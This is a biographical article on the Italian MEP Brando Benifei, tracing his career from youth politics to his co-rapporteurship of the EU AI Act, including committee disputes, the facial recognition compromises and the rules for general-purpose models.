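# Brando Benifei: political career and role in the EU AI Act

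## Who is Brando Benifei, and how did he enter the European Parliament?

Brando Benifei is an Italian politician from La Spezia, a port city in the north-western region of Liguria. He has been a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) for the Democratic Party (PD), Italy's main centre-left party, since July 2014. Outside Italy he is best known as one of the two MEPs who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence.

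### How an MEP's career works

MEPs serve five-year terms and sit in groups based on political family rather than by country. The PD's members belong to the Socialists and Democrats group (S&D), alongside Spanish socialists and German social democrats. Groups matter a great deal to an MEP's career because they share out committee seats, speaking time and the right to draft the Parliament's texts.

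Committees do most of the drafting, each in its own policy field. Substitute members of a committee can attend, speak and even write reports, but they vote only in place of absent full members. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law, one committee takes charge of it. The groups' coordinators, the MEPs who lead each group's work in that committee, then bargain over which group will handle the file. The group that gets it names the rapporteur, who drafts the Parliament's position and leads its negotiations. Two MEPs who share the job are called co-rapporteurs. Every other group can name a shadow rapporteur to follow the file and negotiate on its behalf. Other interested committees may send the lead committee an opinion, which also has a rapporteur, but one with much less power over the final text.

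Some reports never become law. In an own-initiative report, the Parliament sets out what it wants the Commission and national governments to do, and they are free to ignore it. Biographies of MEPs, including several of Benifei's, tend to use "rapporteur" or "responsible for" for all of these jobs.

In July 2019, the PD's MEPs chose Benifei to head their delegation, the body made up of all the party's MEPs (Eunews, 2019). He now chairs a different kind of delegation, the Parliament's official one for relations with the United States, according to the European Parliament's *Brando BENIFEI* profile. The S&D Group's *BENIFEI Brando* page lists him as coordinator on international trade, full member on constitutional affairs and substitute on the internal market.

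### Education and youth politics

Benifei studied at the University of Bologna, the London School of Economics and ISPI, a foreign-policy institute in Milan that also runs courses, according to a biography from the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation. None of the biographies in circulation gives a subject or a degree for any of the three. Only his time at ISPI is dated. He was taking courses there in late April 2014, while he was running for the European Parliament, according to *I Gd hanno il loro candidato europeo* (2014), a short profile from VareseNews, a local news site in Lombardy.

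By then he had been a party member for twelve years. He had joined the Democrats of the Left, the main successor to the old Italian Communist Party, in 2002, the year he turned sixteen. In 2007 it merged with a centrist party to form the PD, and Benifei moved to the new party.

Benifei rose through youth organisations, nearly always working on European affairs. He was responsible for European affairs in the national secretariat of the Young Democrats, the PD's youth wing, and in the PD's regional secretariat in Liguria. According to the German Marshall Fund, he was also vice-president of ECOSY for four years. ECOSY, later renamed Young European Socialists, is the youth organisation of the Party of European Socialists, the EU-wide federation to which the PD's sister parties belong. VareseNews described him as "twice" vice-president, which is consistent with two consecutive terms. His one elected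 office before 2014 with no European focus was a seat on the provincial council of La Spezia.

The best-known product of those years is the European Youth Guarantee. Benifei belonged to the Party of European Socialists working group that "originally drafted" it, according to biographies from the German Marshall Fund and PubAffairs Bruxelles, a Brussels debating forum. The two biographies share whole phrases, so they probably come from one text supplied by Benifei or his office and should count as a single source. Neither describes his contribution to the draft. Turning a party working group's draft into EU policy also required the agreement of national governments.

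That agreement came in April 2013, when the EU's member states adopted the guarantee as a Council recommendation. The guarantee promises everyone under 25 a good-quality offer within four months of losing a job or leaving formal education. The offer can be a job, but it can also be further education, an apprenticeship or a traineeship. Because the recommendation is not legally binding, a young person who receives no offer within four months cannot use it to sue a government. In 2020 the member states extended the guarantee to everyone under 30.

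### The 2014 election

Italy elects its MEPs in five constituencies. Benifei stood in the North-West, which covers Piedmont, the Aosta Valley, Lombardy and his home region of Liguria, and had 20 seats in 2014. Parties win seats in proportion to their national vote. Voters can write the names of up to three candidates from their chosen list, and these preference votes decide which candidates take the list's seats.

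The system puts Ligurian candidates at a disadvantage. Liguria has only slightly more inhabitants than the city of Milan (Liguria Business Journal, 2024), so a candidate with a purely local following will usually lose to one from Lombardy. The same analysis cites Donatella Alfonso, a former journalist and city councillor who stood for the PD in 2024. She received 9,297 preference votes in Liguria but fewer than 1,200 in the other three regions combined, and did not win a seat.

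Benifei's youth-wing contacts helped him campaign outside his home region. The Young Democrats of Varese, in Lombardy, adopted him as their candidate and organised a full day for him in the province on 28 April 2014. VareseNews listed a "political coffee" in Gallarate at ten in the morning, an aperitif in Varese at six, and a debate in Tradate at nine in the evening on integration and the reception of migrants, with the PD deputy Khalid Chaouki.

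He also stood in a very good year for his party. Under Matteo Renzi, then prime minister, the PD won 40.81% of the national vote, almost twice the share of the second-placed Five Star Movement, according to the final count reported by Blitz Quotidiano. That gave it 31 of Italy's 73 seats. A result like this helps candidates in the middle of a list most, because each extra seat goes to the candidate with the next-most preference votes.

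Alessia Mosca, not Benifei, headed the PD's list in the North-West, and she drew about 181,000 preferences, according to Blitz Quotidiano. The citable official figure for Benifei covers only the 118 municipalities of a single prefecture, where he received 156 preferences, according to the Ministero dell'Interno (2024), Italy's interior ministry. He placed seventh among the PD's candidates there, behind Giuseppe Catizone with 360 and Alberto Avetta with 280, neither of whom entered the Parliament. Benifei did, so he must have won his votes elsewhere in the constituency. The partial count does not establish his overall total or his position on the list.

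He was 28, and sources disagree about whose youngest member he was. Eunews wrongly called him the youngest MEP of the 2014–2019 Parliament. The Danish member Anders Primdahl Vistisen, who took his seat the same year, was born in November 1987, almost two years after Benifei. The German Marshall Fund calls Benifei the youngest Italian MEP, while Liguria Business Journal, in an interview from early 2016, called him the youngest Italian in the S&D group. PubAffairs Bruxelles called him "one of the youngest MEPs". Both Italian claims could be true, since the youngest Italian in the Parliament would also be the youngest Italian in his group. The broader claim may well be true, but the S&D claim is safer to repeat because none of these sources compares his birth date with those of Italian MEPs from other parties.

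### The first term, 2014 to 2019

In his first term, Benifei was a full member of the Committee on Employment and Social Affairs and a substitute on the Committee on Foreign Affairs. According to the 2016 interviewer, he spent one week a month in Strasbourg. In the other weeks, he spent four days in Brussels and three travelling around his constituency.

His early work followed directly from the Youth Guarantee. The EU had set up a fund, the Youth Employment Initiative, to help pay for such schemes in regions with high youth unemployment, but the money was slow to arrive because governments had to spend first and claim it back later. In April 2015 the Parliament approved a large increase in the share paid in advance. Benifei handled the file for the S&D group as shadow rapporteur. He told Liguria Business Journal that the change released €1 billion at once, about 30 times the advance originally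 planned, and that Liguria would get €9 million instead of a little over €400,000. Liguria's increase works out at closer to 22 times. The measure brought forward money the EU had already promised without adding to the fund's total, which helped regions that could not wait for it.

The Parliament then made him rapporteur for an own-initiative report on refugees' access to the labour market (2015/2321). He was drafting it in early 2016, just after more than a million people had reached Europe by sea in a single year. At the time, EU law let governments bar asylum seekers from working for up to nine months. In the interview, Benifei said the ban was meant to protect residents' jobs but did the opposite, because people who cannot work legally work off the books and undercut everyone who is paid a legal wage. He added that the OECD and the International Monetary Fund both supported reform.

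The argument is clever because it answers opponents of immigration on their own terms. But it works only if many of the people barred from legal work find illegal work instead, and Benifei gave no figure for that. If most of them wait, the ban costs refugees and taxpayers money but hardly threatens anyone's wages.

He reasoned similarly about a Danish law, passed days before the interview, that allowed the authorities to confiscate asylum seekers' jewellery and other valuables to help cover the cost of their reception. Benifei called it inhumane and argued that it made no economic sense, because the state would take the small savings with which a refugee might have started a business and would end up paying out more than it had collected. He accepted that governments needed to find the money somewhere, but preferred to exclude the cost of reception from the EU's calculations of national deficits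 and to reform the Dublin regulation, which makes the country where a person first arrives responsible for most asylum claims. Italy's government wanted the same reform because the country's location makes it a common point of first arrival.

The Parliament adopted a resolution based on his report in July 2016. Like all own-initiative resolutions, it was not binding. The EU cut the maximum wait from nine months to six in 2024, but as part of a much larger overhaul of asylum law, so the change is hard to credit to Benifei's report.

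Forbes named Benifei to its 2016 "30 Under 30" list for Europe, in the politics category. According to Eunews, he was the only member of the European Parliament on the list. It also included two other Italian parliamentarians, Anna Ascani and Luigi Di Maio, who was then a vice-president of Italy's lower house. Forbes's reasons, which Liguria Business Journal printed in Italian, included his support for a "United States of Europe" and his chairmanship of the Young European Socialists' parliamentary network, which had members from more than thirty countries. Forbes also cited his work on employment files, including the Youth Guarantee, and on how labour questions connect with disability policy, human rights and "the transformations of the digital society".

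Benifei remained committed to European federalism. *Who we are*, a page about the advisory board of the European policy organisation Re-Imagine, lists him as a former president of the Spinelli Group, a network of MEPs who want a federal Europe, and a former vice-president of the European Movement International, a much older group that campaigns for integration.

Benifei's biographies need the most careful reading on the European Solidarity Corps, an EU programme that places young people in volunteering and other community projects. AEGEE, a European student association, called him its rapporteur, and Re-Imagine described him as "responsible for" the programme. The parliamentary record lists him under the employment committee's opinion, which gave him some influence over the text. That committee had a stake in the file because the programme also offered traineeships and jobs. But the Committee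 on Culture and Education was in charge of the report, and its rapporteur led for the Parliament.

By contrast, he was full rapporteur for an own-initiative report on the Middle East and North Africa after the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010 (file 2018/2160). He held the role as a substitute member of the foreign affairs committee, a status that describes voting rights and is a poor guide to how much work a member does. The Parliament adopted the resulting resolution in March 2019, two months before the next European election.

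He also helped run two intergroups, which are informal cross-party groups of MEPs with a shared interest. He was vice-chair of the disability intergroup. The German Marshall Fund lists him as vice-chair of the youth intergroup, while PubAffairs Bruxelles lists him as co-chair, and he may have held each position at different times. The Obama Foundation's *Brando Benifei* profile credits him with leading efforts to ban unpaid internships in most EU institutions. This campaign served the same cause as the Youth Guarantee on a smaller scale, though the profile gives no dates and the campaign may have continued past 2019.

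In 2018 Benifei received a best-MEP-of-the-year title for his work on employment and social affairs. Reviewing the term a year later, Eunews also listed innovation and digital policy among his subjects. These were a sideline at that stage, as neither of the two reports he wrote as rapporteur, on refugees and on the Arab Spring, was about technology.

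## How did he come to work on AI legislation?

### The 2019 election

Benifei returned to the Parliament in May 2019 on the last of the PD's five seats in the North-West. Nationally, the party fell from 31 seats in 2014 to 19, and the League, Matteo Salvini's right-wing nationalist party, came first. Giuliano Pisapia, a former mayor of Milan, led the PD's candidates in the constituency with 262,872 preference votes, according to VareseNews (2019). He was followed by Irene Tinagli, Pierfrancesco Majorino, Patrizia Toia and Benifei, whose total VareseNews did not report. If the PD had won one seat fewer in the North-West, Benifei would have been out of the Parliament and would not have handled the AI Act.

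### The internal market committee

On 2 July 2019, the new Parliament's first day, Benifei moved from a full seat on the employment committee to one on the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection, according to his European Parliament profile.

AI is unlikely to be the reason he moved. Ursula von der Leyen, then the candidate for Commission president, did not promise AI legislation until two weeks later, and the Commission took almost two more years to propose it. That July, Eunews listed his main subjects for the new term as the internal and digital markets, constitutional affairs and employment.

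The move turned out to matter because the Commission based its AI proposal largely on product-safety law. The EU already had common safety rules for machinery, radio equipment, pressure equipment and many other goods, so that a product approved in one member state could be sold in all. The internal market committee handles most of those rules. IEU Monitoring reported that Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, told the committee's members that one of the proposal's two main goals was to "avoid fragmentation". If each government wrote its own AI rules, companies would face up to 27 different sets.

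CEIR's *Future EU Regulation on AI* (2021), a briefing from the European association of tap and valve makers, explained the product route by which an AI system counted as high-risk. The system had to be a safety component of a product covered by one of the listed EU safety laws, or be such a product itself, and that law had to require an outside body to check the product before sale. If the law let the manufacturer certify its own product, the AI did not count as high-risk under this route.

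Some parts of the proposal had less to do with products. They classed certain uses of AI, such as running critical infrastructure, as high-risk in their own right and banned a few practices outright. Those parts gave other committees grounds to claim responsibility for the proposal.

### Head of the PD delegation

Benifei's colleagues elected him head of the PD delegation in July 2019, when he was 33. The head coordinates the party's MEPs and speaks for them in Brussels and Rome. According to Eunews, one of his first priorities was to revive the PD's call for a parliamentary inquiry into possible Russian influence over, and hidden funding of, certain parties, including the League. In June 2020, the Parliament set up a special committee on foreign interference, which had a broader remit but lacked the powers of a committee of inquiry.

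The job also required Benifei to defend decisions made in Rome. In early September 2019 the PD was about to form a government with the Five Star Movement, until then a bitter opponent. Benifei addressed a meeting of PD members in Brussels, some of them sceptical, on the evening that Five Star's members approved the coalition in an online vote. He told them that the PD had to be ambitious and avoid "regressive choices", Eunews reported.

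He held the post for five years under three party leaders: Nicola Zingaretti, Enrico Letta and Elly Schlein. On 23 July 2024 the delegation chose Zingaretti, newly elected as an MEP, to succeed him. De La Feld (2024) reported in *Nicola Zingaretti new head of the PD delegation in Brussels* that the vote was by acclamation but followed weeks of argument within the delegation. By then the PD had 21 MEPs and had overtaken Spain's socialists as the largest national party in the S&D group.

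Leading his national delegation may have helped Benifei get the report on the AI Act. Delegations compete within each political group for the most important reports, and his was the second-largest in its group for most of the term. This is an inference, because the group did not publish its reasons for choosing him.

### The other files of the term

Before the AI Act, Benifei's main law was the Single Market Programme, which provides about €4 billion over seven years for consumer protection, product inspections, support for small businesses, food safety, technical standards and European statistics. He took over as its rapporteur partway through, after the previous Parliament had adopted a first position, and by November 2019 he was reporting to the committee on the negotiations, according to minutes from the European Parliament (2019). The final regulation dates from 28 April 2021, one week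 after the Commission proposed the AI Act, so when he took on the AI file he had just led the Parliament's side in a full negotiation with national governments.

The European Social Fund Plus, the EU's main fund for jobs, training and social inclusion, involved far more money. Benifei was the S&D group's shadow rapporteur for it. In *Cinque anni insieme, l'Europa di domani*, the PD delegation's report on its five years of work, he put the fund at more than €100 billion, with about €13 billion for Italy. He had campaigned for years for the Child Guarantee, a scheme to give children at risk of poverty access to essential services, and was proudest of the money the fund set aside for it.

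He also kept up his campaign against unpaid internships. The Parliament condemned the practice as exploitation of young people's work, and Benifei and his allies then pressed Nicolas Schmit, the commissioner for jobs, to legislate. The Commission published its proposal in March 2024. In the end-of-term report, Benifei described it as including a right to fair pay, which somewhat overstated it. The binding part, a draft directive, mainly protected trainees who already had an employment relationship. The broader call for fair pay was in a separate, non-binding recommendation.

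Benifei's role in other legislation is harder to judge because he described it vaguely. He wrote that he "contributed" to a law on sharing data about short-term rentals and "followed" the one creating a European digital identity. The industry committee was in charge of the digital identity law, and the internal market committee had the final say only on accessibility and on countries' recognition of each other's systems. He also worked on the reform of European works councils, which represent employees in multinational companies, and on a report about child custody in cases of domestic violence. On the constitutional affairs committee, he followed the Parliament's proposals to amend the EU treaties and to gain the right to initiate laws itself.

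Benifei's claim in the report that he had been rapporteur for the toy safety regulation is wrong. The parliamentary record up to November 2024 lists him as rapporteur only for an own-initiative report (2021/2040) on how governments had applied the earlier toy safety directive. Parliament adopted his report in February 2022, and the Commission did not propose the regulation until July 2023. The regulation's rapporteur was Marion Walsmann, a German Christian Democrat. Benifei's report was an early part of the same debate, but it did not change the law.

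### The special committee on AI

Benifei took his first formal post on AI in September 2020, when he joined the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age. The Parliament had created it to study how AI would affect the economy and society and to recommend policies. Like all special committees, it was temporary and did not handle legislation. Benifei remained a member until it finished its work in March 2022.

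Benifei was also the committee's shadow rapporteur, according to a 2023 European Commission speaker biography. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, drafted its final report. The committee heard from the Commission, including in a joint session with the internal market committee where Vestager presented the AI proposal. Benifei was a member of both committees.

Meanwhile the internal market committee was preparing an own-initiative report on the digital single market and the use of AI for consumers. On 26 January 2021 Benifei tabled 24 amendments to it, which Parltrack's *24 Amendments of Brando BENIFEI related to 2020/2216(INI)* reproduces from the Parliament's records. One would have added the principle that "what is illegal offline is illegal online" and a warning against dismantling existing single-market rules. This consumer-protection argument applies to online shops and platforms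 as much as to AI. It also fits the Commission's approach three months later of extending existing safety law to a new technology.

### How the AI Act reached Benifei

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. On 27 May, the coordinators of the internal market committee met to decide which political group would handle the proposal.

Under the committee's points system, each political group has a budget of points that reflects its size, and it spends them on the reports it wants. The S&D group got the AI Act for two points, according to the committee's minutes, *Zápisnica zo schôdze, ktorá sa konala 26. mája 2021* (2021). The centre-right European People's Party spent the same number on a new machinery law, which the Commission had proposed alongside the AI Act. In October the S&D group spent another two points on the law that gave phones and other devices a common charger. All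 three laws took the same number of points because the number depended on the type of report, not on how much of the economy the law covered.

The minutes record which group was chosen but not which person. Benifei was appointed later, on 9 June according to CEIR, one day after the Parliament formally sent the proposal to the internal market committee.

Benifei was the AI Act's rapporteur for the internal market committee, as the Parliament's summary of the file, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), confirms. He got the job through his group's place on that committee. Some biographies wrongly link the role to the special committee. According to a speaker biography on an OECD events site, for example, he joined the special committee in 2020 and became rapporteur "in this capacity". The special committee's work gave him useful preparation for the AI Act, but it could not have appointed him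 because it had no power over legislation. It also closed in March 2022, more than a year before the Parliament adopted its position on the Act. The confusion is understandable, since the special committee's chair, Dragoș Tudorache, later became Benifei's co-rapporteur.

### The dispute between committees

CEIR expected Benifei's appointment to let the internal market committee start drafting amendments. Instead, four other committees contested that committee's control of the file, and work stalled for the rest of the year.

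The choice of procedure affected how much power each committee had. Under a joint procedure, two committees draft and vote on a single report together, each with its own rapporteur. An "associated" committee has less power, but more than one that only gives an opinion. If an associated committee has exclusive competence over part of a law, the lead committee has to accept its amendments to that part. If competence is shared, the rapporteurs are supposed to agree on a text.

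Anna Cavazzini, the German Green who chaired the internal market committee, asked to keep sole charge and offered the other committees weaker forms of cooperation. The committee chairs involved met online on 29 September but failed to agree. On 8 October the Conference of Committee Chairs, which tries to settle such disputes, recommended that her committee share the lead with legal affairs, according to the minutes in the European Parliament's *Protokols* (2021). The civil liberties committee, which had asked to be the partner, would have received only an associated role. A week later, Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) reported that the recommendation seemed to have renewed the conflict.

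The Conference of Presidents, which consists of the Parliament's president and the leaders of the political groups, made the final decision. On 1 December it kept the joint lead but replaced legal affairs with civil liberties. The committee's minutes for the following month, the European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 25 januari 2022* (2022), record the full sequence.

| Committee | What it wanted | Recommendation of 8 October 2021 | Decision of 1 December 2021 |
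|---|---|---|---|
| Internal market | Sole lead | Joint lead | Joint lead |
| Civil liberties | Joint lead | Associated, shared competence | Joint lead |
| Legal affairs | The lead | Joint lead | Associated, exclusive and shared competence |
| Industry | The lead | Associated, exclusive and shared competence | Associated, exclusive and shared competence |
| Culture | Associated role | Associated, shared competence | Associated, shared competence |

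The minutes include no reason for the change, but the civil liberties committee had a strong case for sharing the work. The proposal covered threats to fundamental rights as well as unsafe products, and it banned practices such as social scoring by governments. A committee that mostly works on consumer goods was not an obvious choice to handle those questions alone.

Under the settlement, Benifei gave up sole charge of the file. He would now have to agree on every major point with Tudorache, a Romanian liberal from the Renew Europe group, before negotiating with the national governments. He had also lost time to the dispute, which Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) says lasted seven months, counting from the Commission's proposal. National governments had first discussed the Act on 27 May, the same day the S&D group secured the report.

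The delay became a standard example of what was wrong with the Parliament's procedures, and Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022) opened with it. Despite the new rules, committees fought again in 2025 over amendments to the AI Act, and the Parliament once more put the internal market and civil liberties committees in joint charge (Bertuzzi, *Committees' dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament*, 2025).

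The two committees held their first joint debate on 25 January 2022, nine months after the proposal. Members questioned Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for digital policy, for two and a half hours, according to Table.Media's *European Parliament starts negotiations on AI regulation* (2022). In a statement beforehand, published in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release, Benifei said the aim was to "protect citizens and consumers, and stimulate positive innovation at the same time", with particular attention to small firms and start-ups. He argued that people would trust AI more, and so use it more, if the law required it to be safe and respect their rights. As in his work on refugees' right to work, he made an economic case for a social protection. His argument assumed that people were holding back from AI because they distrusted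 it and that the new rules would cost companies less than the extra trust was worth, but he could not yet show either.

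## What did he do as co-rapporteur of the AI Act?

The AI Act regulates uses of AI according to the risk they pose. It bans a short list of practices, including social scoring, AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. These remain legal, but developers must reduce risks, keep logs and make sure that people can oversee the system. Lighter transparency rules cover uses such as deepfakes, which must be clearly labelled. Developers of general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, have separate duties, with extra ones for the most powerful models. The Act places few or no new obligations on most other AI.

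The Commission's 2021 proposal already contained the bans, the duties for high-risk systems and the transparency rules, so Benifei mainly worked on changing those parts and adding rules for general-purpose models. He shared this work with Dragoș Tudorache. Every change needed a majority in the Parliament and then the agreement of national governments.

### The draft report

In April 2022, the two MEPs completed their *Draft Report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (Benifei and Tudorache, 2022), describing its contents as "the points on which the co-Rapporteurs could easily agree". The draft is therefore a good guide to their shared positions, and its gaps give a fair idea of where they differed.

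They agreed to ban predictive policing, meaning software that estimates how likely a particular person is to commit a crime, because it conflicts with the presumption of innocence. Their additions to the high-risk list included AI that shapes children's development, influences voters, counts votes, decides which patients doctors see first or determines who can get health and life insurance. Public authorities would have to register their high-risk systems in an EU database. The Commission could step in where a violation affected three or more countries.

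Some of the co-rapporteurs' changes helped industry. The Commission had wanted developers to use "error-free" data, which is close to impossible with large datasets. The co-rapporteurs made this a goal to pursue as far as possible.

The co-rapporteurs left facial recognition and rules for supervised testing of new systems out of their draft because they had not yet settled these issues, according to *MEPs finalized draft artificial intelligence proposal*, a news item from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed the ban on predictive policing but noted that it did not cover software that forecasts crime by neighbourhood. EDRi's *The European Parliament must go further to empower people* also called for organisations that use risky AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights and publish the results.

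Benifei took up that last idea when he and Tudorache presented the draft to the committees on 11 May 2022. He said he would ask for an assessment that took better account of vulnerable people, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'*. The final law includes a mandatory fundamental rights impact assessment, but its scope is narrower than EDRi wanted. It applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and some uses in banking and insurance. It is the clearest example of a provision that Benifei personally announced and that survived the negotiations.

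### The votes

Members then tabled their own amendments, including hundreds on biometrics, and the political groups negotiated for the next ten months. In late April 2023 the groups agreed that each had to support the compromise and none could table alternatives, an MEP told Euractiv, according to Digital Watch's *European Parliament moves closer to adoption of AI Act* (2023).

On 11 May 2023, the internal market and civil liberties committees adopted the text by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The full Parliament followed on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*, a Parliament announcement reprinted by the Serbian journalists' association NUNS.

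Benifei's profile on the Parliament's website lists him as a full member of the civil liberties committee only from 9 May to 14 June 2023. He joined two days before the committee vote on the AI Act and left on the day of the plenary vote, but the profile gives no reason for either change.

The Parliament could now negotiate with the Council, which represents national governments, in closed meetings known as trilogues, where the Commission also takes part. The last trilogue began at three in the afternoon on 6 December 2023, broke off after 22 hours, resumed on 8 December and ended with a deal shortly before midnight. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, put the total at 37 hours in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023). On 13 March 2024 the Parliament approved the agreed law by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. Support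 had grown slightly since June, and abstentions had almost halved.

### Live facial recognition in public places

Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces, or other physical traits, with a database. Police can do this live, as people walk past a camera, or later, from recordings. The Commission proposed to ban only live use by police, with exceptions for finding victims of crime, preventing terrorist attacks and catching suspects in serious cases.

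At a panel debate in autumn 2021, Benifei supported the ban but called its exceptions too wide, according to *Resistance to biometric mass surveillance is growing*, a press release from Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party MEP who campaigned on the issue. Benifei warned of "massive abuses" in countries where the rule of law and the separation of powers were weak. This is a strong argument against the usual safeguard of requiring police to get a judge's approval. Approval protects people only if the judge is independent, and judges in such countries may not be.

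Unlike Benifei, Tudorache said in 2021 that he did not think a ban was the right approach, according to *Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban on biometric mass surveillance*, an article from Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of campaign groups. By June 2022 he supported a ban on live biometric identification, but not on later identification from recordings. Benifei was among the MEPs who asked for a ban on both. That September Tudorache announced that most of his group, Renew, wanted a ban too. "The mood has changed," he told Politico, as quoted in Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*. Renew had concluded that exceptions for the police would be very difficult to control.

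The May 2023 text banned live identification completely. Police could still identify people from recordings, but only to prosecute serious crimes and only with a judge's approval. Benifei had therefore persuaded the Parliament fully on live identification and partly on recordings.

Governments wanted fewer limits on the police. France considered facial recognition necessary for public safety, and some governments wanted to allow live identification to prevent a "substantial threat" to critical infrastructure, according to Biometric Update. In a June 2023 interview for Euradio's *Plénière au Parlement*, Benifei said that he did not believe facial recognition cameras made anyone safer and that the governments were divided. He and nine other MEPs also hosted an event that ended with several commitments to reject any deal without a ban on biometric mass surveillance, according to Patrick Breyer.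 Three weeks before the final trilogue, Benifei told a privacy conference that the Parliament would not compromise on fundamental rights, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights*.

The Parliament did compromise in its negotiations with the Council. Baccini (2023) reported in *22 hours not enough* that police uses were still blocking a deal after the first 22 hours. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported that the Council was ready to make concessions on other bans but wanted to concede as little as possible on security. The table compares the committees' text with the law that the Parliament approved in 2024.

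| Practice | Committees' text, May 2023 | Final law, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification in public | Banned | Banned for police, except to find victims and missing people, prevent terrorist attacks or find suspects in listed crimes |
| Identification from recordings | Banned, except to prosecute serious crimes with a judge's approval | High-risk; police need authorisation and a link to a criminal offence |
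| Predictive policing | Banned if based on profiling, location or past offences | Banned if based only on profiling or personal characteristics |
| Emotion recognition | Banned in policing, border control, workplaces and schools | Banned in workplaces and schools |
| Untargeted scraping of faces for databases | Banned | Banned |

The final exceptions for live identification closely resemble those Benifei called too wide in 2021, although negotiators tightened them. The Commission's proposal would have let police search for suspects in 32 categories of crime, and the final law lists 16.

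The rules on using biometric recognition on recordings became looser even after the deal. In December 2023 the European Parliament announced that police could use the technique only to search for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime. By March 2024 its description referred just to a criminal offence. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal and shadow rapporteur on the file, had complained in January that the text on biometric recognition no longer matched what negotiators had agreed. She blamed Spain, which had negotiated for the governments, and called its conduct "unspeakable", according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024).

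Rights groups were harsher about the deal. Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty International said in the organisation's *EU* statement that the EU institutions had in effect approved "dystopian digital surveillance". Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said that "huge flaws" would remain regardless of what the Parliament had won, as quoted in LAist's *Europe reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules* (2023).

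The Act itself gives police no new power, because a country that wants them to use live facial recognition must first pass its own law within the Act's limits. But Reclaim Your Face warned in 2022 that a list of exceptions could serve as a "blueprint" for such laws. That risk is real, because a government can now present live facial recognition as something the EU has considered and accepted.

Benifei defended the deal in general terms. "Obviously we had to accept some compromises but overall very good," he texted the Associated Press on the night of the agreement. In a Parliament press release, he credited the Parliament's "resilience" with keeping rights and freedoms at the centre of the law. Before the final vote, he told members that, thanks to the Parliament, Europe would ban unacceptable AI practices. These statements are consistent with the bans that survived, but none explains why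 he accepted police exceptions he had opposed for two years.

### Rules for general-purpose models

When Benifei became co-rapporteur, hardly anyone in Brussels was discussing general-purpose models. The 2022 draft addressed them mainly through a statement that the Act should not exempt any type of AI in advance. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and EU governments agreed on their common position a week later, too early to take full account of it.

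The Parliament had more time, and its 2023 text required developers of general-purpose models, then often called "foundation models", to assess and reduce risks, meet environmental requirements and register in an EU database. It also required companies whose models generate text or images to disclose that AI had made the content and to publish summaries of the copyrighted material they had trained on. Benifei told Euradio that the summaries would help authors claim compensation if they thought a company had infringed their rights.

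He expected little resistance. He said in the same interview that many governments supported the Parliament's approach, though he could not rule out "strong lobbying by various interests" that might change their minds.

Five months later France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models underlying AI systems. They wanted the law to cover the systems and their uses, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for the models, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*. Developers would follow a code of conduct and publish technical information about their models. France hoped to help European start-ups compete with American companies. The three countries have almost half the EU's population, so with one more government's support they could have blocked the law in the Council.

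"We are not prepared to accept light self-regulation for the most powerful models," Benifei said in *Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules* (2023), a report from ANSA, Italy's main news agency. But he was open to a narrower scope. He also wanted to keep parliamentary oversight and opposed leaving key decisions to the AI Office, the new Commission body that would supervise the models, according to *Don't Spy EU*, a page from the Italian digital rights group Hermes Center. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that other negotiators in the Parliament also rejected the three governments' proposal.

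In the first 22 hours of the December trilogue, negotiators provisionally agreed on two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models. All of these developers must prepare technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their models' training content. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers. The law presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that the Commission can change.

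Benifei got the binding law for the most powerful models that he had publicly insisted on. The three governments got lighter duties for all other models and a large role for codes of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply until the EU has formal technical standards. The AI Office oversees the drafting of those codes, so it was left with many practical decisions that Benifei had not wanted it to make. After the deal, he promised that the Parliament would "keep a close eye" on how the rules worked in practice.

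### The burden on companies

Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* reported that business groups complained about the cost of complying. Daniel Friedlaender, who headed the European office of a technology lobby group, said that crucial details were still missing. Axel Voss had raised a similar concern in 2022, when Benifei and Tudorache presented their draft, warning them against hindering the development of AI.

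Benifei's main reply was that the heavy duties cover only a small part of the AI in use. He told Euradio that everything outside the banned and high-risk categories would be "very lightly regulated". He also pointed out in March 2024 that the AI Office would help companies prepare before the rules took effect. The first point is fair, but it concerns how many systems the law covers and doesn't address the costs for a small company with one high-risk product.

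The negotiators reduced the burden on developers. In June 2023 Benifei explained that a developer who thought a system on the high-risk list was harmless could ask national authorities for an exception. Under the final law, developers decide this themselves, but they must document the decision and register the system. Rights groups listed this opt-out among the law's biggest loopholes.

### How much of the Act was his?

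Trilogues take place in private, and the co-rapporteurs signed the draft together, so outsiders cannot credit most of the work to either one individually. This includes the ban on predictive policing, the longer high-risk list and the exact wording of the duties for general-purpose models.

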